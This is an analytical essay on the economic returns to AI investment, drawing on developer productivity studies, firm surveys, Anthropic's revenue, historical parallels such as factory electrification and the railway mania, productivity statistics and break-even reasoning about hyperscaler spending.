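AI may not have caused all of this. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. In their main estimate, AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over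 time. AI probably raised output, but how much is quite uncertain.

Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, much faster than output. If the main estimate is right, AI accounted for about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, at a cost of roughly $60 each. By comparison, a developer who costs an employer $15,000 a month and submits 21 pull requests without AI costs about $700 per pull request. AI therefore looks cheap even if the estimate is much too high, provided that the extra pull requests are about as useful as the others.

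Nobody measured how useful the pull requests were. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. The number of bug fixes grew faster than the number of new features, but the records can't show whether AI had written the code that contained the bugs.

Checking the code became harder because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers made up the difference. Developers didn't later have to undo a larger share of changes, but some defects take years to appear.

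He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because this company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use. Even there, the gain on code that dated from before 2022 was only about 12% and not statistically significant. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI did not help experts on mature projects in early 2025.

### From written code to software that people use

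Programmers can write far more code without producing much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table shows the effect of agents that work alongside the developer.

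| Output per developer | Change after adopting an agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | +109% |
| Pull requests | +65% |
| Releases of finished software | +20% |

With the effects of earlier autocomplete tools and later autonomous agents included, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. The calculation assumes that autonomous agents had no effect on releases, which slightly exaggerates the gap between commits and releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, so most of the gain still did not carry through to releases.

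The gain shrinks because each stage needs human work as well as the output of the stage before. If programmers write three times as much code but nobody has more time to test it, the team can't release three times as much software. In the researchers' model, when the output of one stage is multiplied by *A*, the output of the next is multiplied by (*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*). Here *θ* is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and *ρ* reflects how easily that output can substitute for human work. The values that best fit their data are *θ* = 0.75 and *ρ* = −3. A *ρ* that low means the earlier stage's output can hardly substitute for human work.

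| Increase in output | If code triples | If code increases tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| One stage later | +53% | +59% |
| Two stages later | +30% | +32% |
| Three stages later | +19% | +20% |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59%. The researchers fitted the model to autocomplete, which helps people only with writing code. Agents that work alongside developers increased commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts, probably because they also help with later stages. If future agents can test and release software reliably, more of the gain will reach users.

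The researchers also found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either most of the additional apps are poor or people have trouble finding the good ones.

App stores are a decent test of consumer software, but they leave out the programs that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most. The results still matter for interpreting revenue, because AI labs charge for the tokens used to write code whether or not anyone uses the software.

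### The claim that 95% of company pilots fail

The most famous statistic against AI in business comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the summary quoted in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and 95% of them were getting no return.

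Accounts of the MIT report define a successful pilot differently. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the report as finding that 5% of pilots were "extracting millions in value" and that most had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Estrada (2025), whose Fortune article helped spread the claim, wrote that about 5% achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". A pilot that cost $50,000 and saved $200,000 would have an excellent return but would not meet either definition.

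The MIT report's evidence is also thin. It is based on interviews at 52 organisations, a questionnaire answered by 153 senior leaders at conferences, and a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects. The organisations weren't a random sample, and the researchers relied on what people told them instead of company accounts. The report found that only about 20% of organisations had piloted a tool built for a specific task, and 5% had put one into successful use. About a quarter of those that tried therefore succeeded, which is not unusual for new business software.

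According to Fortune (2025), the same report also found that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. The financial results of a formal pilot would not include any time these workers saved. So although *The GenAI Divide* is reasonable evidence that companies found it hard to profit from AI in early 2025, it is poor evidence that the models were useless.

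### Surveys of firms

The consulting firm McKinsey surveys a larger group of companies about AI every year. Its 2026 survey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

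FM magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that 80% of respondents thought AI had improved individual productivity. Only 37% saw any effect on their company's earnings. ITPro describes this share as unchanged from the previous survey, but that survey's report, by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), gave 39%, so the share was either flat or slightly lower.

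Several things could explain the difference between 80% and 37%. Saved time raises profit only if employees do something valuable with it or the company needs fewer of them. Competition can also force companies to pass the savings on to customers. And many respondents probably don't know how AI affected their company's earnings. The question also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the 37% would stay the same if every company in that group doubled its gains.

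Broader surveys also found small effects. In a study of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 90% said AI had not measurably changed their firm's headcount over three years (reported in AI News, 2026). A Danish study of 25,000 workers found modest gains in productivity and almost no change in pay or hours (covered in Workplace Insight, *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*).

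Because these findings concern jobs and pay, they are better evidence for Dwarkesh's argument than revenue is. However, both studies mostly cover the years before companies used agents widely. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) finds that investment in AI did make firms more productive, mainly through employees with AI skills who built up knowledge specific to the firm. Such knowledge takes time to build, so it may not show up in a survey of recent adopters.

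Figures for how many firms use AI at all are less informative, because they count a firm with one user the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI. They also depend on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, which also covers, for example, a bookkeeper who consults a chatbot. The reported adoption rate jumped, so joining the old and new figures into one series would greatly exaggerate the growth.

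### Customers who buy more

Companies' spending is harder to dismiss than their survey answers. The Tribune (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September 2026. Anthropic calculates this by taking all customers who paid it at least $1 in the third quarter of 2025 and dividing their total payments in the third quarter of 2026 by their total a year earlier. The calculation counts customers who left as zero and excludes new ones. According to OnlyCFO, Anthropic also excludes subscribers to Claude Pro and Max, whose plans have fixed prices.

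A ratio of this kind is weak evidence about the typical customer. Suppose ten companies each paid $10,000 in the earlier quarter. A year later, five have left, four still pay $10,000 and one pays $860,000. Their total spending has risen from $100,000 to $900,000, so retention is 900% even though half the customers have left.

Anthropic's growth comes from a broader set of customers. More than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million with it in the year to September, and about 250 of them spent at least $10 million. But two customers provided 24% of its revenue in 2025, so a few companies could still strongly affect the ratio.

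Existing customers seem to account for much of Anthropic's revenue. If its growth was steady through the second half of 2025, its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.3 billion. If a fifth of this came from the excluded subscriptions, the remaining customers would have increased their spending ninefold to about $9 billion, more than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

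Customers' increased spending is some of the best evidence that businesses find frontier models useful. A company that has used Claude for a year knows how often it fails and what it costs, and could have bought a cheaper model. It is unlikely that so many customers would increase their spending so much if the models were useless, though a few might do so to follow fashion or because they feared falling behind.

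Repeat buying doesn't show that customers' profits have risen. OnlyCFO doubts that most of them are seeing faster growth or lower costs. A company that spent $500 on a test in 2025 and $500,000 on a company-wide trial in 2026 raises the ratio before it knows whether the larger purchase was worthwhile. Start-ups can keep buying for years with their investors' money. Spending in late 2027 will be better evidence, because by then many customers will have had a full year to judge the much larger bills.

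### Customers who cut back

Some companies have already begun to economise on AI. Bernstein and Cummings cite reports in the Economist that firms are cutting their AI spending and in the New York Times that AT&T is moving more of its work to open-source models. Cabot Wealth (2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the consulting firm Accenture has capped its spending on Claude at $29 a month per employee, though employees can exceed the cap if they charge the extra to a specific internal budget. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may switch to cheaper models if the best models' extra abilities don't justify the price.

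These decisions are stronger evidence about price than about whether AI is useful. Accenture's cap suggests it doubts the value of some of its employees' AI use, but it still pays for the rest and makes exceptions for projects that can justify the cost. AT&T evidently thinks cheaper models are good enough for some of its work. Both decisions reduce Anthropic's revenue, but neither company has stopped using AI. Companies that tried AI and then gave it up would be much stronger evidence for the sceptics.

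Cabot Wealth's main criticism is that the success stories in Anthropic's prospectus are weak outside a few fields. The examples from software and drug research are impressive. Salesforce reports a 151% increase in output per developer, and Bristol-Myers Squibb cut the time to answer one kind of research question from two months to five minutes. But PayPal's sales staff saved an average of only 45 minutes a week, staff at the International Rescue Committee, a charity, saved about an hour and a half, and lawyers in a study of 31 firms saved 4.3 hours. Anthropic presumably chose its best examples, so the average customer probably gains less.

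Small time savings can still justify the purchase. At $50 an hour, 45 minutes a week is worth about $160 a month, more than five times Accenture's cap. But the savings look much less adequate beside the investment. Anthropic's prospectus values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year. If AI saved every knowledge worker 45 minutes of a 40-hour week, the time would be worth about $750 billion a year. Even if customers handed over all of that, it would be less than a third of the $2.4–3.0 trillion in additional revenue that companies are estimated to need by 2030. If every knowledge worker saved the lawyers' 4.3 hours a week, the time would be worth $4.3 trillion a year, and the companies would have to collect more than half of it.

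## Earlier technologies, delayed returns and national productivity figures

Defenders of the spending often argue that savings as small as 45 minutes a week are only the beginning, because earlier technologies also did little for productivity until people reorganised their work around them. The best-known version comes from the economic historian Paul David. Computers were spreading through American business in the 1980s while productivity growth was very low, and in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David found a precedent in the electrification of factories.

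### Why electric motors took forty years

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this arrangement limited factories. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, even if the work called for a different order. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole building.

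American factories probably first ran machines on electricity in 1883. For years after that, most owners who bought motors used them only to replace the engine. A textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, got its electricity from a dam upriver, but its motors stood in the basement next to the old engines and turned the same shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The owners got cheap power, but the change solved none of their other problems.

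In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so they could switch off a department that had no work. This typically saved 20–25% of the coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

The large gains came from putting a separate motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. With no shafts overhead, a factory could arrange its machines in the order the work was done, move them easily and run cranes above them. New buildings could be light and single-storey, because they no longer had to support heavy shafting. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

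Those reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and better evidence is scarce. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that it is hard to measure how electricity affected individual factories because the original census records were destroyed. The national figures at least show the timing.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machinery in American factories |
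|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay in productivity gains from electrification largely to old factories. A plant built around shafts could run for decades, and it seldom paid to scrap one just to change how its machines were powered. Utilities also cut the real price of electricity substantially after about 1914, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plants.

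Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to capital and labour, had grown by less than 1% a year for about thirty years. It then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, with growth accelerating in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

Electricity was not the only cause of the growth in American manufacturing productivity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had new reasons to use labour well. In Britain, which provides a rough check, factories were about as electrified as American ones by the late 1930s, but manufacturing productivity growth rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright think American schools and managers account for part of the difference.

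A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is in much the same position as the Taftville mill. This is the most convincing part of the analogy, and it fits Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that most of the extra code programmers produced was held up at stages that still needed people.

But much of the early delay came from shortcomings in the technology. The first motors were too weak for most uses, and in 1891 steam was still cheaper for factories that needed a lot of power. Anyone who concluded from that year's motor sales that motors were of little use to a large factory would have been right, but would have been wrong to expect the same in 1929.

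David and Wright think the precedent can show that it is too early to be disappointed with a technology, but not that a surge in productivity must follow, or when. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, a few years after David's article, and faded about a decade later.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that official statistics can make a technology's early years look worse than they are. A firm that adopts the technology has to retrain staff, redesign its processes and work out new products. Statisticians mostly don't count this work as investment, although it can be as valuable as new machinery.

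Economists usually measure total factor productivity (TFP) as the part of output growth that growth in inputs can't explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

If a firm moves workers from making goods to redesigning its processes, its labour input stays the same while its measured output falls, so its total factor productivity (TFP) seems to fall. Later, the new processes help produce goods, but because nobody counted them as capital, TFP seems higher than it is.

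Suppose a firm's 100 workers make $10 million of goods a year. In year 1, ten of them spend all their time redesigning how the firm works, so output falls by $1 million. In year 2, they go back to making goods, and the new process adds $0.3 million a year to output.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output ($ million) | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Unmeasured investment ($ million) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
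| Contribution of the new process ($ million) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Measured productivity (year 0 = 100) | 100 | 90 | 103 |
| True productivity (year 0 = 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

True productivity is the ratio of everything the firm produces, including the new process, to everything it uses. It stays constant in this example, but measured productivity dips and then rises above where it started. This shape gives the J-curve its name.

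If the redesign had been a waste of time, measured productivity would have gone from 100 to 90 and back to 100. The year 1 figure would have been the same as if the redesign had worked, so a dip in productivity is not evidence that a rise will follow.

For a whole economy, official figures understate a year's TFP growth by roughly *m* × *s* × (*g*<sub>I</sub> − *g*<sub>K</sub>). Here *m* is the unmeasured investment that goes with each dollar of measured investment in the technology, and *s* is that measured investment as a share of output. The growth rates of the investment and of the capital stock are *g*<sub>I</sub> and *g*<sub>K</sub>. If *m* is 2, *s* is 1%, and investment grows by 40% a year while capital grows by 10%, official figures understate TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points. If investment growth then slows to 5%, they overstate it by 0.1 points. The understatement should therefore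 be largest during an investment boom like the present one.

In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether AI could already explain a slowdown in American growth. The economy had grown 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, which was worth about $107 billion in 2017. Companies' measured investment in AI was $26–39 billion, so AI could explain the slowdown only if each of those dollars came with $2.70–4.10 of unmeasured investment. They considered that plausible for 2017 but not for the years before, when AI investment was much smaller.

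Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure after counting unmeasured investment linked to research, software and computers. This adjustment for earlier technologies was much larger than the effects of AI, which a revised summary of the paper calls "small but growing".

Their estimates of *m* come from share prices. When investors value firms at more than their measured assets, and the excess rises with spending on software, for example, the method attributes the excess to unmeasured assets that go with software. That is reasonable over several decades of data, but during a bubble it would count investors' overoptimism as hidden capital. Anyone who used the method to defend today's AI investment would be assuming that today's share prices are right.

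Evidence from individual firms avoids this problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data on early users of AI in industry, most of which had short-run disruptions and later improvements. A dip and a recovery in the same firms is much better evidence for a J-curve than a dip alone. The paper also places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of such a curve, because companies have bought the tools but not yet built good ways to specify and check the work. That may be true, but the recovery in programming is still a forecast.

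### Railways and fibre-optic cable

Some defenders rely less on slow adoption than on the value of infrastructure built before there is demand for it. Their usual example is the British railway mania of the 1840s, which was larger relative to the economy than the AI boom. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, though companies did not build all of them. Spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, compared with a national budget of about £50 million.

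Odlyzko calculates that the same share of GDP, about 7%, would have been over $1 trillion in the United States when he wrote. The four hyperscalers plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026, a little over 2% of American GDP.

Investors lost a great deal. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York & North Midland Railway, which had originally cost £50 and had once risen to £120, were down to £20 by the end of 1849. Charles Darwin's main holding, the London and North Western, had fallen about 55% from its peak. The companies kept building after share prices collapsed because a finished line would at least earn something.

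Traffic still grew, from roughly 70 million passengers on British railways in 1850 to more than 150 million in 1860. Passengers and businesses got faster and cheaper transport, and many landowners, engineers and contractors had already been paid. People who argue from losses overlook the distinction the Economist drew in 1855, when it called the railways "an honour to our age and country" mechanically, but "great failures" commercially.

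The railway mania of the 1840s is still a poor model for investors. A mania about half its size in the mid-1830s had also ended in a crash, but a few years later its railways were succeeding and the crash looked premature. Odlyzko argues that this experience misled investors in the 1840s into counting on delayed returns again, which helped to ruin them. They ignored trustworthy figures showing that there would not be enough traffic to produce the profits they expected.

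In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked Odlyzko and two other historians of bubbles, William Quinn and John Turner, about the usual consolation that Britain at least got its railways. They were less positive. The right comparison is with what Britain would have built without a mania, which might have been a similar network, finished later and with fewer duplicate lines.

The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s was much smaller. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks in the United States at around $100 billion. Executives at the telecoms company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by nearly 2,000 over three years, compared with eight for yearly doubling. Internet use could therefore grow extremely fast and still leave most of the new fibre idle.

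WorldCom and Global Crossing both went bankrupt in 2002, WorldCom after a large accounting fraud. Global Crossing had spent many billions of dollars on its network, and a Singaporean company later bought a controlling stake in the business for $250 million. Owners who had bought fibre so cheaply could afford to sell capacity at low prices. For years, this benefited households and internet companies, including some of today's hyperscalers.

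### A network that few people needed

Railways and the internet are easy to remember because they succeeded. Iridium, a satellite-phone network that began as a Motorola project, cost about $5 billion and used 66 satellites. It opened in November 1998 and went bankrupt nine months later with only about 20,000 customers. Its phones were bulky, cost around $3,000 and worked badly indoors. While Iridium was building its network, ordinary mobile phones became cheap and good enough for most of the business travellers it was meant to serve.

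New owners bought the system for $25 million and built a steady business serving soldiers, ships and people in remote places. The technology was useful, but to far fewer people than its investors had assumed, and that number did not grow to match their expectations with time. In 1999 its defenders could have cited the history of electrification, just as defenders of AI do now. If cheap open-weight models become good enough for nearly everything, as Baker expects, the most expensive frontier models could end up in a similar niche.

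### What an AI crash would leave behind

Track and fibre also last much longer than chips. A Victorian railway route can carry trains for well over a century. Fibre laid in 1999 could still carry data twenty years later, and far more of it once engineers had installed better equipment at each end. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, so if most of the demand for AI comes in the late 2030s, today's chips won't be available to meet it.

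Some of the investment would still be useful if returns took a long time to arrive. Buildings and power connections last for decades, and Bernstein and Cummings assume that buildings account for about 40% of AI spending. Published research and open-weight models would also remain available, although models go out of date even faster than chips. The railway defence therefore applies to perhaps two fifths of the money, and the rest has to earn its return before it goes out of date.

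### Slow adoption or missing abilities?

In a December 2025 essay, Dwarkesh rejects slow adoption as an explanation for AI's low revenue, at least outside programming. He attributes the low revenue to models' inability to learn on the job.

Dwarkesh illustrates the point with a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Dwarkesh thinks this misses why people are worth hiring. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody would build a new training programme for every such small task. A person can learn each task from a little explanation.

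As evidence, he points out that the laboratories pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such things by themselves.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the main opposing argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing better methods, developing useful products, and the slower process by which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Hospitals, banks and courts adopt new tools cautiously because mistakes there can have serious consequences and because regulators often require caution. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite factory electrification, and they expect AI to take decades to spread even if the methods improve quickly.

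The two sides disagree less about today's models than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that current AI is unreliable, and Dwarkesh accepts that it is useful for programming. They mainly disagree about what would happen if AI had the abilities of a skilled person. The electric motor was a component, and factories had to change before they could get much out of it, whereas Dwarkesh imagines AI as a worker who adapts to the factory as it is.

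Dwarkesh's comparison with skilled immigrants, which he borrows from Steven Byrnes, supports this only up to a point. A good programmer can move to another country and be productive within weeks, but a skilled surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to repeat years of training before being allowed to operate. An AI surgeon would presumably face at least as much resistance. Much knowledge work needs no licence, though, and for that work his argument is strong. If models could do it as well as people and far more cheaply, it is hard to believe that nearly every employer would ignore them for decades.

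Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that AI was spreading much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. He described two fast exponential trends, one in what models can do and another, slightly behind it, in how widely people use them. His evidence was Claude Code, which individual programmers and start-ups had adopted months before large companies did. Large companies had access to the same product, but their lawyers, security teams and purchasing departments had to approve it first.

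Dwarkesh repeated his point that AI should be easier to hire than a person. Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which he thought was as fast as anyone could reasonably expect. He runs Anthropic, so he has an obvious interest in this view.

His position has held up fairly well since. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about seven times its revenue for all of 2025. That growth would be hard to explain if firms needed decades to adopt anything new. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the models have little economic value, although programming still accounts for much of their use.

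The evidence on large companies is less favourable to Amodei. In McKinsey's survey, companies with revenue above $1 billion were nearly twice as likely as smaller ones to be scaling up agents. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity and Costs* also finds adoption rising especially among large firms. Amodei was probably comparing large companies with technology start-ups, which are not typical small firms. Lawyers and purchasing departments do not seem to be the main obstacle to adoption for most businesses.

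If Amodei is right that the delay is months rather than decades, slow adoption can't explain why AI revenue is still so low compared with wages in most kinds of office work, because companies have had capable chatbots since 2023. Either the models still lack abilities that those jobs need, as Dwarkesh believes, or firms need much longer than months to redesign the work.

### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

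If AI were already changing the economy, national productivity figures might show it. In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, which varies a lot from quarter to quarter. A year earlier, that rate was 4.9%, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026), although productivity had risen by only 1.9% over the preceding twelve months. Longer periods are more informative, so the table includes revised annual figures from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

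| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The extra 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019 have added up to nearly 5% more output per hour, a substantial improvement. But its timing doesn't match the history of AI very well. The period begins three years before the release of ChatGPT, and growth has been slower since 2024, even though companies' use of AI has risen steeply. Unmeasured investment could now be holding the figures down, as the J-curve suggests, but the same explanation could be given if growth had been zero.

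Economists have been cautious about crediting AI with the improvement in productivity. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*, from October 2025, cites a Goldman Sachs analysis that found the improvement concentrated in technology and related fields such as scientific research, engineering and consulting. These are some of the fields where AI is most useful, but the bank thought it "probably premature to ascribe all of the acceleration to AI". The same fields had also invested heavily in cloud computing and ordinary software.

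In a January 2026 report carried by The Business Times, Reuters wrote that an AI spending boom had probably fuelled the productivity growth of late 2025. Spending on AI can raise measured output even if the models are useless, because building a data centre counts as output. The same report quotes economists who think trade and immigration policy had reduced both the demand for workers and their supply. A company that can't find staff, or is afraid to hire, may produce more per hour for reasons unrelated to AI.

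Employment figures show little sign that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Hours worked rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, and layoffs in September were little changed at 1.6 million. Labour's share of output did fall to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Widespread automation could reduce labour's share, but it had already been falling for two decades.

### Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity

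Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low forecast in 2024. He estimated that AI would raise American TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He thought that firms could profitably use AI within that time for tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy, and he multiplied this share by an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks. He then lowered the estimate to less than 0.53%, because the early trials had mostly studied tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check.

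Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth is about 0.06 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the improvement in productivity growth since 2019. If he is right, the effect will be too small to pick out in the national figures.

Both of Acemoglu's inputs are uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If AI affected twice as many tasks as he assumed and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be about 2.6%. Later in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same framework and got gains of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years, their median adds up to about ten times Acemoglu's forecast.

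Anthropic published a higher estimate in November 2025. Its researchers had Claude estimate how long the tasks in a sample of its conversations would have taken people without AI. They concluded that the models of the time could raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade if the whole economy used them. The figure left out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work outside the conversation, which the programming studies suggest can be considerable.

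Acemoglu's forecast now looks too low, though it may not be. He relied on studies of models from 2023 and earlier, before agents could do much. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so his 0.66% is worth roughly $200 billion a year. The Atlanta Fed's survey implies that American firms will spend about $280 billion on AI in 2026. If they get $480 billion of benefits from that spending, an average of about $1.70 per dollar, the net gain of $200 billion will match his ten-year total in two years. That return seems possible for spending on programming but doubtful for much of the other spending.

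Even the highest of these forecasts falls far short of transformative AI. An extra 1.8 percentage points a year would raise output per hour by about 20% after a decade, an excellent result for an ordinary technology but not an industrial revolution. All three forecasts cover AI that helps with existing tasks and leave out AI that does research by itself, which is what most people who expect a sudden transformation have in mind.

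### What would show that returns are not merely late

The claim that returns lag is hard to refute if nobody says how long the lag will be. Electric motors took about 36 years to supply half of the power in American factories. On that schedule, generative AI would have until the late 2050s to produce returns, and disappointing results before then would not count against the claim. To make the claim testable, its defenders need to name results that should appear sooner.

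Firms that have already reorganised are the best place to test whether slow reorganisation is delaying returns. If it is, companies that finished redesigning their work in 2025 should now be pulling ahead of similar companies that did not. The software company that He and colleagues studied is a good candidate for this test, though nobody measured the value of its extra code. If such companies are no more profitable or productive than their competitors by about 2028, slow reorganisation can't be the reason for the delay, because they will have had several years to adjust.

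Use of older models offers another way to test whether firms are slow to adopt AI or the models haven't been capable enough. A model as good as the best of 2024 now costs very little. If firms are merely slow, they should keep finding new uses for models of that quality for years to come. If use grows only when better models arrive, then ability was the limit and Dwarkesh is right. Anthropic's accounts offer some support for his view, since models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. But customers may be using these newer models for tasks they first gave to older ones, so the figure doesn't settle the question. Data on what each customer uses models for, and when each use began, would be much more useful.

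The spread of gains across industries also matters. Electricity raised productivity growth in nearly every branch of manufacturing within the same decade. If by 2030 AI has produced clear gains in software, research and customer support but hardly any elsewhere, it will look more like a very good tool for certain kinds of work than like the electric motor, which brought broad gains after a delay.

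## What investors' decisions and market prices reveal

Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI years before anyone can run those tests. Some people take this spending as evidence that the revenue must be coming. They argue that executives at the hyperscalers know more about AI than most outsiders and would not risk so much money unless they expected AI to transform the economy. Sceptics who make the argument from losses instead infer from the missing revenue that AI isn't useful.

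### What the spending implies if it makes sense

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) quantifies the optimist's argument. In its model, the amount of equipment a company should own rises in proportion to the equipment's productivity. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, that was enough to maintain equipment worth about $620 billion.

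Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies to invest $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027, enough to raise the capital stock to about $1,670 billion and keep it there. That is 2.7 times the old stock, so either AI has made this part of the economy about 2.7 times as productive or the companies are wasting money. The total includes $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no company has issued a forecast. If the companies spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, the multiple would be about 2.4.

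Even a 2.7-fold gain would add only roughly 5% to American GDP by 2030, because the AI sector produced only about 3% of output before the boom. Wachter and Wachter also describe futures in which AI adds 20% or 58% by then, but these require one or two further jumps of the same size. They give another jump a 50% chance in each of two years. They chose that figure to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and did not derive it from what companies spend.

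They also point out that their calculation shows what managers believe, which can be wrong. The people who laid too much fibre in the 1990s also expected their investments to pay off.

### A bet that loses nine times in ten

Heavy spending doesn't show that managers think success is likely. Suppose a company can spend $100 billion on data centres that have a 10% chance of earning $1,500 billion, if AI transforms the economy, and a 90% chance of earning only $20 billion. On average, they earn (0.10 × 1,500) + (0.90 × 20) = $168 billion, or $68 billion more than they cost. Building them is a good bet, even though the company has a 90% chance of losing $80 billion.

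The bet breaks even if the chance of success is about 5.4%. That threshold depends heavily on how much the company would earn if it succeeded.

| Earnings if AI transforms the economy | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $500 billion | 16.7% |
| $1,500 billion | 5.4% |
| $5,000 billion | 1.6% |

An outsider who sees the company build can't tell which row matches its managers' beliefs. They might think that transformative AI is quite likely and would be fairly profitable, or that it is very unlikely but would be enormously profitable. The example also weakens the sceptic's argument, because a company can lose this bet without having made a mistake.

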